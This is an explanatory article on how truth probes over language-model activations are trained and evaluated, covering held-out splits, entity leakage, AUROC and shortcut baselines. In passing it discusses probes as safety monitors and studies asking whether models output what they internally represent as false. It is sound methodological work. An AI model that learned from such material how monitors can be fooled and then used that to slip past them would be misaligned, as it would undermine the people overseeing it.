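# Shortcuts, Entity Leakage and Held-Out Splits in the Evaluation of Truth Probes

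## How a truth probe is trained and tested

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). The probe receives only these activations, and training it does not change the model. Researchers hope that the activations for true statements differ systematically from those for false ones.

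People build truth probes either to find out whether language models represent truth internally or to monitor the models. For the first purpose, a simple formula that recovers truth from activations would be evidence that models represent it. For the second, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, describe activation probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time, and one that adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Both uses rely on the probe's test score, but on a badly chosen test, a probe that picks up telltale words, statement length or familiar names can score as well as one that tracks truth. So it matters how researchers compiled the statements and which ones they held out for the test.

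### Six labelled statements

Here is a tiny but complete dataset. Its sentence frame comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Real datasets range from a few hundred rows to more than a million.

| Row | Statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city of Lima is in Peru. | true |
| 2 | The city of Lima is in Japan. | false |
| 3 | The city of Osaka is in Japan. | true |
| 4 | The city of Osaka is in France. | false |
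| 5 | The city of Lyon is in France. | true |
| 6 | The city of Lyon is in Peru. | false |

The template is the fixed frame, "The city of {city} is in {country}". Entities fill its slots. The subject is the entity that comes first (Lima), and the object is what the sentence claims about it (Peru). The relation is the kind of fact stated, here which country a city is in. Relation and template are easy to confuse when a dataset has only one of each, but "Peru is the country that contains Lima" states the same relation through a different template. Polarity is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. All six rows are affirmative; "The city of Lima is not in Peru" would be negated, and false. Rows 1 and 2 form a minimal pair, a true and a false statement that differ only in the words that determine the label.

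Each city occurs once in a true row and once in a false one, as does each country, and every row has seven words, so neither a single word nor the length of a row predicts the label. If all three false rows contained "Brazil" instead, a probe that detected only that word would get every row right. The word would then be a shortcut, meaning a feature other than truth that predicts the label in the data at hand. Wu and Wei guard against this shortcut by taking each false object from another subject in the same relation, for which it is the true answer, as in the six rows.

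A shortcut can also be something other than a word. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists stylistic cues, topic priors and corpus frequency among the things that vary with truth in natural text. Even the six carefully constructed rows have this problem. "Lima" and "Peru" surely appear together in print far more often than "Lima" and "Japan", so the familiarity of the pairing matches the label in every row.

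### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits a statement into tokens, assigns each token a vector, and revises the vectors layer by layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers. The researcher has to choose which token's vector to read.

Probes usually use the activation at the last token. In models of this kind, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Rows 1 and 2 both begin "The city of Lima is in", so their activations are the same until the country name. By the full stop, the model has processed the whole statement, which is why Poulis and colleagues take the activation there. The full stop also has an advantage over the country name just before it. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from the last word instead,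 statements sometimes clustered by that word, with those ending in "China" landing together whether they were true or false.

Six statements thus become six vectors, each with a label of 1 (true) or 0 (false). From here on the words are gone.

A linear probe computes a score for each vector x:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each of the 4,096 numbers, and w·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b shifts all scores by the same amount. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a statement lies. This is why papers on truth probes often use the phrase "truth direction". The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a probability that the statement is true. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12.

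Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that give the labels of the training rows high probability. Logistic regression does this by minimising a loss, summed over the N training rows with vectors x_i and labels y_i:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y_i log σ(w·x_i + b) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(w·x_i + b)) ] + α‖w‖²

Only one of the two terms in the brackets is nonzero for any row. A true row with a score of 2 adds −log 0.88, or about 0.13, to the sum. A false row with the same score adds −log 0.12, or about 2.13. Because confident mistakes add so much to the sum, the fitting procedure shifts the weights to remove them. The last term penalizes large weights, and the researcher sets its strength α by trying several values on a separate portion of the data.

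This form of the formula comes from *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which uses it to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The same formula can be used for truth because it isn't specific to either property. Only the labels tie the probe to truth, so any other feature of the activations that matches the labels lowers the loss in the same way.

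A good fit on the training rows is very little evidence that the probe works. With 4,096 weights and six rows, some choice of w will almost certainly reproduce any labels, even labels assigned by coin toss. So researchers fit the probe on one part of the list and score it on another.

### More of the same

The simplest way to make a test set is to hold out a random sample of the dataset's rows, which is called a row-level split. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, train on a random 80% of a dataset and use the other 20% when they test on that same dataset. A row-level split detects one kind of failure, in which a probe has only memorised its training rows and so does badly on new ones.

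Extending the small table to 1,000 cities in 40 countries, with one true and one false row per city, gives 2,000 rows, of which 1,600 go into training and 400 into the test. Each test row has about an 80% chance of having the other half of its minimal pair in the training data. Nearly every country in the test rows also appears dozens of times in training, and the template, relation, topic and polarity are the same in all 2,000 rows. If the false rows tend to contain "Brazil", they do so at about the same rate in the training and test sets. A probe that learned to treat "Brazil" as a sign of falsehood therefore passes the test, even if the rows are shuffled and split again.

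The score on a random test set estimates how well the probe would do on more rows from the same list. It is the right number to report if the probe only needs to work on such rows, but most papers on truth probes make broader claims.

A random split can make a probe look worse as well as better, as the six rows show. If row 2, "The city of Lima is in Japan", is removed and the probe is trained on the other five, Lima and Japan each appear only in a true row among those five. A probe that relies on names will therefore wrongly call row 2 true, and it will also misclassify any other row removed instead.

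*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a real case involving a probe for a different property, whether the text in a prompt conflicts with what the model has memorised. The examples came in nearly identical pairs, one with a conflict and one without. A random row-level split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy on activations from layer 8 fell to 0.244, about half of what guessing would give. When the split kept each pair together, accuracy at the same layer was 0.56. Both tests used the same model and examples, so the difference comes from how the examples were split.

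### What a researcher can hold out

The alternative is a grouped split, which keeps all statements that share a given feature together in either the training set or the test set. That feature is the held-out unit, and the researcher's choice of it determines what the test measures.

| Unit held out | Example | What the score then tests |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Row 2 goes to the test, row 1 stays in training | Whether the probe does more than memorise single statements |
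| Minimal pair | Rows 1 and 2 go together | Whether it works without a near-copy of the test row in training |
| Entity | Every statement about Lima goes | Whether it works on names that it never met in training |
| Template | "Peru is the country that contains Lima" and all others so worded | Whether it survives new wording for a familiar kind of fact |
| Relation | All statements about birthplaces | Whether it works on a new kind of fact |
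| Topic | All statements about chemistry | Whether it works in a new subject area |
| Whole dataset | A list that other people built in another way | Whether it works when content, format and method of construction may all change at once |

In the six rows, holding out a minimal pair also holds out its city, because each city has only one pair. If Lima also had a row about its river or its population, that row could stay in the training set when the Lima pair was held out.

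Published tests differ considerably in how they separate training data from test data. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models hold but fail to state, trained its probe on 500 questions from each of four relations, filtered so that no fact overlapped with the test set. The probe was therefore tested on new facts from relations it had been trained on. Wu and Wei hold out whole relations. Their truth dataset has 37 relations with one template each, so a test statement differs from every training statement in both its kind of fact and its wording. *Truth is Universal* (2024) trains on all topics but one and tests on the one left out, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise requires a probe to succeed on statements from a different domain. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) makes the broadest split, training on one task and testing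 on another. A paper could report any of these results as performance on "held-out" data, so a reader can't tell from that term alone how much the test data differed from the training data.

The table's order from narrow to wide is also only approximate, since a wide unit does not always contain the narrower ones. A researcher who holds out every statement about military service may still have trained the probe on the birthplaces of the same soldiers. The test then covers a new relation but reuses names from the training set, unless the researcher also groups statements by person.

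Even if entities are the only concern, the six rows cannot be split so that no city or country appears on both sides. Row 1 shares Lima with row 2, row 2 shares Japan with row 3, row 3 shares Osaka with row 4, and so on to row 6, which shares Peru with row 1. Reusing the true countries as false ones removed the "Brazil" shortcut, but it also linked the rows. A researcher can either hold out cities and accept that countries recur, or discard rows.

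### AUROC

A probe gives each test statement a score, and papers usually summarize these scores with one number, the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a test set has three true statements, which the probe scores at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones, which it scores at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. (These are probabilities, after the logistic function; the raw scores have the same order and would give the same result.) Pairing each true statement with each false one gives nine comparisons. The 0.9 is higher than all three false scores, while the 0.7 and the 0.4 are each higher than two. The true statement therefore scores higher in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

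The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, we lower a threshold from 1 to 0 and call every statement above it true. The curve plots the share of true statements above the threshold against the share of false ones. When the threshold passes the first false statement, at 0.8, one of the three true statements is already above it. When it passes the second and third false statements, all three true ones are. The area is the average of these three shares, (1/3 + 1 + 1)/3, which is 7/9 again.

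AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no threshold, and the b in the probe's formula doesn't affect it because b adds the same constant to every score. AUROC compares each true statement with every false one in the test set, not just with the false one in its minimal pair, so the true statement about Lima also has to outscore the false ones about Osaka and Lyon. Some papers instead report an error measure, such as Wu and Wei's 1 − AUROC, which would be 0.22 here.

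An AUROC of 1 means that every true statement outscores every false one. At 0.5, the probe ranks true statements above false ones no more often than chance. Below 0.5, it tends to rank false statements higher. At 0, every false statement outscores every true one, so reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 1. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and the countries they lie in. In some early layers of the model, these probes were close to perfect on test statements of the same kind but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated versions. They still separated true statements from false ones, but negation reversed the ranking.

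## Two readings of a high probe score

Suppose a probe correctly labels 83% of statements on a topic absent from its training data. Some researchers take this score as evidence that the model represents truth (the truth reading), because names and topic words from the training data are of little use on a new topic. Others treat the score as a fact about the dataset until someone has ruled out shortcuts (the dataset reading), because a new topic can still share some shortcuts with the training topics.

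### Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics

The truth reading first appeared in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). The paper argues that, to predict what follows a sentence, a model needs some internal sign of whether the sentence was true, and that a classifier should be able to find that sign. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this a misconception, while a text that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to other planets.

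To test this, they needed statements on several separate topics. They found no such list, so they compiled 6,084 statements on six topics. For five of the topics, they used tables, taking a true statement from a row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and making it false by substituting a value from another row, chosen at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth, general scientific facts, they used ChatGPT to generate well-known facts and then their opposites, such as "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density". Two people checked these, and the 48 facts that either of them questioned were dropped.

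Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. For each of the six topics, they trained the probe on the other five and tested it on that topic, repeating this three times and averaging the results. They did this at five of the 32 layers in each of two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B.

| Topic left out | Statements | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama-2-7B, layer 16 | BERT |
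|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Inventions | 876 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Companies | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

These are accuracies, and guessing gives 0.50. The layers shown had the best test averages, so their scores are slightly inflated. The worst layers averaged 0.64 and 0.71.

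The last column, the most useful one for the dispute, comes from the same kind of classifier trained on the vectors of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. BERT's vectors also carry information about the words of a sentence, so a telltale word that worked across topics should have helped there too, but the average gain was at most four points.

Azaria and Mitchell tested on held-out topics because they wanted the classifier to extract "the LLM's internal belief, rather than learning how information must be aligned" to count as true. For the same reason, they trained only on the six topics before testing on a second set, 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written and three people had labelled. Training on some of these statements would probably have raised accuracy, but the classifier could then have learned which types of generated sentence tend to be true. Accuracy at the best layer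 was 0.64, rising to 0.71 after they used 30% of the statements to set a stricter cut-off for "true".

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reproduced the six-topic results with minor deviations. Marks and Tegmark used linear probes to argue for the truth reading. It is still unclear how far testing on a held-out topic rules out other explanations for a high probe score.

Testing a probe on a held-out topic does not rule out shortcuts that both topics share. Statements about cities and statements about companies both name countries ("Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States"), and country names can predict truth even when the false values are drawn at random. Suppose 40% of the companies on a list are American and the rest are spread thinly over many countries. "United States" then appears in 40% of the true rows. In the false rows, it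 can appear only for the 60% of companies that are not American, and it is drawn for roughly 40% of those, or 24% of all false rows. A statement that names the United States is therefore true about 62% of the time. If the list of cities also over-represents the United States, the cue carries over to the held-out topic. BERT's 0.55 on companies suggests that such cues contributed little here, but BERT may also encode them in a less usable form than Llama does.

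Azaria and Mitchell also shuffled the labels at random, and accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. They concluded that the classifier must exploit real patterns and not just memorise. That's right, but shuffling breaks the labels' link to every shortcut as well as to truth, so accuracy would fall whichever the classifier used.

Their title goes beyond what the score shows, since "knows when it's lying" implies that the model outputs what it represents as false. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared linear probes with direct questions to the same models. For GPT-J, probes were right on 71.0% of a set of crowdsourced claims and direct answers on 50.4%, though on another dataset the gap was under one point. In most disagreements, either the probe or the answer had low confidence. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently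 wrong were common on only one of three datasets. These results weaken the case for calling this lying, but not the more modest claim that activations carry information about truth.

### Guessing the label from half the example

The dataset reading comes from research on natural language inference. In this task, a system takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". To build the Stanford dataset, SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each type. Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, a classifier given only one of them should do little better than always predicting the most common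 label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which takes its premises from more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same guessing strategy.

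The crowd workers' habits had made the labels predictable. A quick way to contradict a scene is to write that nobody is there, or that the people in it are asleep. Adding a reason or a purpose quickly produces a neutral hypothesis but also makes it longer, and half of all hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. The instructions may also have contributed. Their worked example used "animals" and "outdoors" in the entailed sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

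Gururangan and colleagues then re-evaluated three systems that read both sentences. They divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best system scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. The score of 72.7% limits that conclusion, because a system that relied only on the cues that misled the hypothesis-only classifier would have failed on the hard examples. The overall score combined real inference with shortcuts, and nobody could have told from it how much each contributed.

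In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On another of the six it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. It did not beat the most-common-label baseline on the other four, so shortcuts of this kind are not inevitable and each dataset needs to be checked separately.

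To find the words responsible, they computed how often each word w came with each label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

"Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses examined, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. But the shortcut wasn't always a word. In one dataset, the builders had made non-entailed hypotheses by replacing a single word of the premise, which often produced bad grammar. In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly called entailed were grammatical, but only 20% of those it correctly called not entailed were. Builders of truth datasets do much the same thing when they swap one country or atomic number for another.

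The analogy with truth probes is imperfect, however. Poliak and colleagues found that some of their classifier's successes rested on background knowledge, for instance that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. In language inference that is partly cheating, because the answer is supposed to depend on the premise. A truth statement has no premise, and judging whether Lima is in Peru takes only background knowledge. Researchers therefore can't hide half of the example, but they can remove the language model. A text-only baseline learns from the words and labels of the training statements and has none of the knowledge that the model acquired from its own training data. If such a baseline predicts the test labels, predicting them doesn't require that knowledge.

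### Why the lesson reaches activations

The activations that a probe receives still encode the words of the statement. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that language models of the usual kind map different inputs to different activations, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from those activations. According to the summary in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the main theorem concerns the activation at the last token, which truth probes usually read. In principle, that activation therefore still contains any information that a text classifier could exploit.

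Information that is recoverable in principle need not lie along a direction that a linear probe can use, but information about word identity often lies along one. Marks and Tegmark saw statements cluster by their last word, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise words. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict parts of speech from a set of 45 tags. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict these tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on it.

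Activations also carry information that a text-only baseline can't get from a small training set, such as how common a phrase is, so a probe may use shortcuts that no reader of the text would notice. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tests Azaria and Mitchell's probe among others, argues that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance", a strong form of the dataset reading.

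### High compared with what?

An intermediate view is that a score is meaningless until its split and baseline are reported. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the model. Researchers have used guessing the most common label, simpler word vectors, and the same probe on a randomised copy of the model as lower baselines, and human performance as an upper reference point.

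Hewitt and Liang tested two probes on real part-of-speech tags and on a control task with random tags. On the real tags, the linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network scored 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. The difference between a probe's real and control scores, which they call selectivity, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high score on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about the model, because the network learned random tags almost as well.

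Accuracy on a control task also has a ceiling, which is the share of test words that occurred in training plus chance accuracy on the rest. The same would be true of a truth dataset if a researcher gave every city a random label. A probe could beat chance only on cities it had seen in training, so the test would directly measure how much recurring names raise accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects that the random tags in control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. Belinkov adds that it's unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of whole sentences, and truth is one of those.

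A more basic problem is that a truth probe can have high selectivity without having learned anything about truth. A probe that identifies false rows by the word "Brazil" alone would do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. The claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property is therefore too strong. Like Azaria and Mitchell's shuffled labels, the random-label control detects memorisation but not shortcuts.

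Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a baseline that does catch shortcuts in the text. The floor is the score that a classifier gets from a simple description of the input, such as short runs of words and letters. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. A probe's result is then the share of the room between them that it recovers:

recovered share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

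One of Garg's examples uses the probes of Marks and Tegmark. On statements that compare two numbers, a text classifier that sees only the wording reaches an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on those statements can show almost nothing about the model. When probes are trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the floor, which is the accuracy from wording alone, drops to 0.49, and the published probes reach 0.97. They therefore cover (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the floor and a ceiling of 1. The same score of 0.97 is strong evidence here but would be weak evidence if the probe were also tested on number comparisons. Such percentages are approximate because a better text classifier could raise any floor.

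The formula also applies to Azaria and Mitchell's averages. With BERT's 0.54 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, their probe closes about 36% of the gap on OPT-6.7b and 63% on Llama-2-7B. BERT is only a rough stand-in for a text-only baseline, because it has some knowledge of its own.

### Five questions that divide the readings

A text-only baseline on the same split shows whether the label can be predicted from the words or the length alone. If the baseline stays near 0.5 while the probe scores high, that favours the truth reading. If it matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence about the model, though the model may still represent truth. Baseline performance varies by dataset. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six surface features and no language model, and reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a hallucination benchmark, but 0.525 on BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions.

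To test whether overlap in entities raises the score, researchers can hold the probe and the data fixed and replace the row-level split with one grouped by entity. A large drop would favour the dataset reading, because it would mean that the probe had relied on familiar names. If the score barely changes, it did not come from the names. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tried this with two probes on questions about scientists and found a clear difference for one and almost none for the other.

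If a probe still works on new templates, negations and topics, that favours the truth reading, provided that a text-only baseline fails on the same transfer. Failure is harder to interpret. The failure on negated statements, which Levinstein and Herrmann reported before Poulis and colleagues did, fits the dataset reading. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B failed on some transfers, in one case with an AUROC of about 0.28, while a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. A general truth direction may therefore exist even when training on narrow data doesn't recover it. On the dataset reading, however, the probe trained on all the domains could have learned each domain's shortcuts.

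Some confounders may remain under every split. If true statements are more familiar than false ones in all the available data, familiarity will still predict truth in both the training and test sets, whether the split holds out a topic, a template or a relation. Statements where familiarity and truth disagree, such as popular errors, can help separate the two readings. Scores that track truth on these statements support the truth reading, and scores that track familiarity support the dataset reading. In a short list of test sentences from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7b assigned its highest probability to "The Earth is flat", but their probe gave the sentence a 0.03 chance of being true. This result fits the truth reading, but deciding between the two would take many more sentences of this kind.

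The choice of metric can also change the verdict on the same probe. On the sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, the probe at the best layer had an accuracy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.76, because it ranked the sentences fairly well but called too many of them true. If a probe still ranks true statements above false ones within each topic and only the cut-off moves, the result is consistent with the truth reading, although a monitor with a fixed cut-off would still make mistakes. The dataset reading becomes more likely if a high AUROC disappears when statements are compared only within topics. On pooled data, a probe can raise its AUROC by ranking one topic above another if the first happens to contain more true statements.

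## Can the label be read from the words or the length alone?

How well a text-only baseline does depends mostly on how people wrote or collected the statements.

### How cues get into a dataset

Telltale words are usually a side effect of the method for producing the false statements. If the true statements come from an encyclopedia and the false ones from a language model, the two groups differ in style as well as in truth.

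Word frequencies can still differ between the two groups when one writer produces both. For a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, Wu and Wei had the language model Claude write both halves of each pair and asked it to keep as many words the same as it could. During the writing, a program counted words and listed those that had appeared more often on one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. Even so, among 522,671 pairs, those with "own" only in the harmless request outnumbered those with it only in the harmful request by 14,815. For "never", pairs with the word only in the harmful request were more common, by 13,896. Editing afterwards reduced these differences to 5,988 and 7,377.

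The definition of AUROC shows how much a single word gives away. Suppose a word occurs in a share p of one class and a share q of the other, and a classifier scores only its presence. It ranks a pair correctly when the word is in the first statement and not the second, and it ties when the word is in both or neither. With ties counting half,

AUROC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

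For "own", p − q is 14,815/522,671, or 2.8%, so the word alone gives an AUROC of 0.514. That is barely better than chance, but a classifier can combine thousands of such words.

Hedges and negations can reveal much more about the label. The correct reply to a popular myth is often that nothing happens or that there is no evidence for it, while the myth is a flat assertion. If 30% of the true answers in a dataset contain "not", "no evidence" or "may", and 5% of the false ones do, a classifier that only checks for those words has an AUROC of 0.625.

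Dates can also be a cue when a probe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. Questions about events after the model's training data ends are harder and tend to name a year, so "2025" in the question becomes a sign of a wrong answer.

A cue can also lie in the relation between two words. One true statement in Wu and Wei's truth dataset is "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", and the false version replaces "Gen'ichi" with "Angelo". A reader who has never heard of Kawakami can tell which is true by comparing the spellings. Counting how often each word appears in true and false rows would miss this cue, because "Gen'ichi" and "Angelo" could each be equally common in both.

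### Length as a cue

Suppose the true statements in a dataset have 12 words on average and the false ones 10, and that lengths in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. A classifier scores each statement by its number of words. Its AUROC is then the probability that a random true statement is longer than a random false one. The difference between the two lengths is also normally distributed, with a mean of 12 − 10 = 2 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. So

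AUROC = Φ(2/4.24) = Φ(0.47) = 0.68

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. A difference of two words, which someone skimming the list could easily overlook, is enough for a score that might pass for a weak truth signal. With a difference of one word, the AUROC would be 0.59.

Making the average lengths equal doesn't always remove the length cue. Suppose both groups average 12 words, but the standard deviation is 2 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Word count then gives an AUROC of 0.5, but distance from 12 words gives 0.70, because very short and very long statements are mostly false. A linear probe could use this only if some direction in the activations separated average lengths from extreme ones. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, removed conversations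 from their probe's training data until sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones had the same mean length. They also matched topic, number of turns and several other properties, and still expected subtle differences between the classes to remain.

Length matters most in research on hallucinations, the fluent but false answers that language models sometimes give. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to three sets of questions. Another language model judged which answers were correct. Answer length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Eigenscore, a detector that measures how consistent a model's activations are across several sampled answers, reached 0.747 and 0.694, and its scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of sampled answers,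 did better than length on both models, at 0.773 and 0.732. None of these detectors learns from labels, so they aren't truth probes. A trained probe has more opportunity to use length, because training on labels rewards it for doing so.

The labeling procedure can itself create a length cue. In many studies of hallucination, an answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, is at least 0.3. The score is twice the number of words shared in order, divided by the combined length of the two texts. If the reference has three words and a 20-word answer contains all three in order, the score is 6/23, or 0.26, so the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. On one of the three question sets, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral was 0.873 with these labels and 0.669 with labels from the language-model judge.

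Length can predict errors simply because longer responses have more chances to contain one. In one dataset analysed in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Responses of three and 18 sentences would produce the same percentages if each sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error. A monitor could reasonably use length to predict errors, but its score would not be evidence that the model represents truth. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only length reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence, question type and one further feature raised it to only 0.858. On narrowly targeted questions, where all the answers were short, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.449.

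Researchers can check for a length effect by computing the AUROC separately for texts of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector called the Latent Critic, dividing outputs into four equal groups by number of characters. The AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four groups, so differences in length between them can't explain the detector's performance. The paper concludes that length does not confound the detector. This is slightly too strong, because the group with the longest outputs ranges from 174 to 854 characters, and length could still have an effect within that group. Among the longest tenth of outputs the AUROC was 0.865, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 31 examples.

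### Building a text-only baseline

A text-only baseline tests for many cues at once. The usual version represents a statement by its words, weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), and fits the same kind of classifier as the probe.

1. Take the probe's own division into training and test data. If the probe's test holds out whole relations, the baseline's test must hold out the same ones.
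2. Give every word w in a statement s a weight, count(w, s) × log(N/n), where N is the number of training statements and n the number of them that contain w. In the six-row table of cities, "city" occurs in every row and gets log(6/6) = 0, while "Lima" occurs in two and gets log(6/2) = 1.10. Common words thus count for little.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these weights with the same loss as for the probe, and choose the penalty α in the same way.
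4. Score the test statements and compute the AUROC.
5. If the probe's test uses several folds, meaning that parts of the data take turns as the test set, repeat the steps for each fold. Report the average and the spread next to the probe's.

Many researchers also count pairs of adjacent words, which lets the classifier pick up phrases such as "no evidence".

In the six rows about cities, every name is equally common in true and false rows, so the two groups get the same average score whatever weights the baseline classifier gives to the words. Even after training on all six rows, it can't score every true row above every false one, because a weighted sum of single words can't represent the fact that Lima goes with Peru. A baseline score far below 0.5 also signals a problem, usually that the two halves of minimal pairs have been divided between the training and test sets.

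Other baselines look for other cues:

| Baseline | What the classifier receives | What it can detect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | The number of words or characters | Unequal length | Blind to content |
| TF-IDF | Words and adjacent pairs of words | Telltale words, hedges, years | Misses how subject and object relate |
| Spelling overlap | The letters that subject and object share | "Genichi" and "Gen'ichi" | Works only for that cue |
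| Text embeddings | A vector from a separate language model | Tone, topic, reworded cues | May contain knowledge of the facts |

Text embeddings are the most demanding of these baselines. Azaria and Mitchell used one in their BERT comparison. Probing a copy of the model with random weights serves a similar purpose without bringing in knowledge from another model.

A probe AUROC of 0.9 against a baseline of 0.5 is easy to interpret, but a smaller gap may come from chance or from how the layer was chosen. With 200 true and 200 false test statements, an AUROC of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, though comparing the probe and the baseline on the same statements usually makes the gap less uncertain. Choosing the best layer favours the probe. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, takes the best of 29 layers for the probe and the best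 of four text baselines, and warns that margins within a couple of percentage points of zero may come from this selection.

The size of the gap also doesn't show which cues the probe uses. A probe at 0.80 may use the same cues as a baseline at 0.70 plus some others, or it may use entirely different ones. To find out, a researcher can group the test statements by baseline score, as with length, and compute the probe's AUROC within each group. If the probe still separates true from false statements that the baseline scores alike, it uses information that the baseline doesn't.

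### Wu and Wei's public datasets

Wu and Wei ran a text-only baseline on publicly available safety datasets, using TF-IDF on single words and adjacent word pairs. They started with 27 datasets and excluded one because it had a single template and 53.6% label leakage between its training and test data. They kept all examples from the same conversation or template in the same fold, and 14 of the remaining 26 datasets had enough usable folds to score the baseline. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14.

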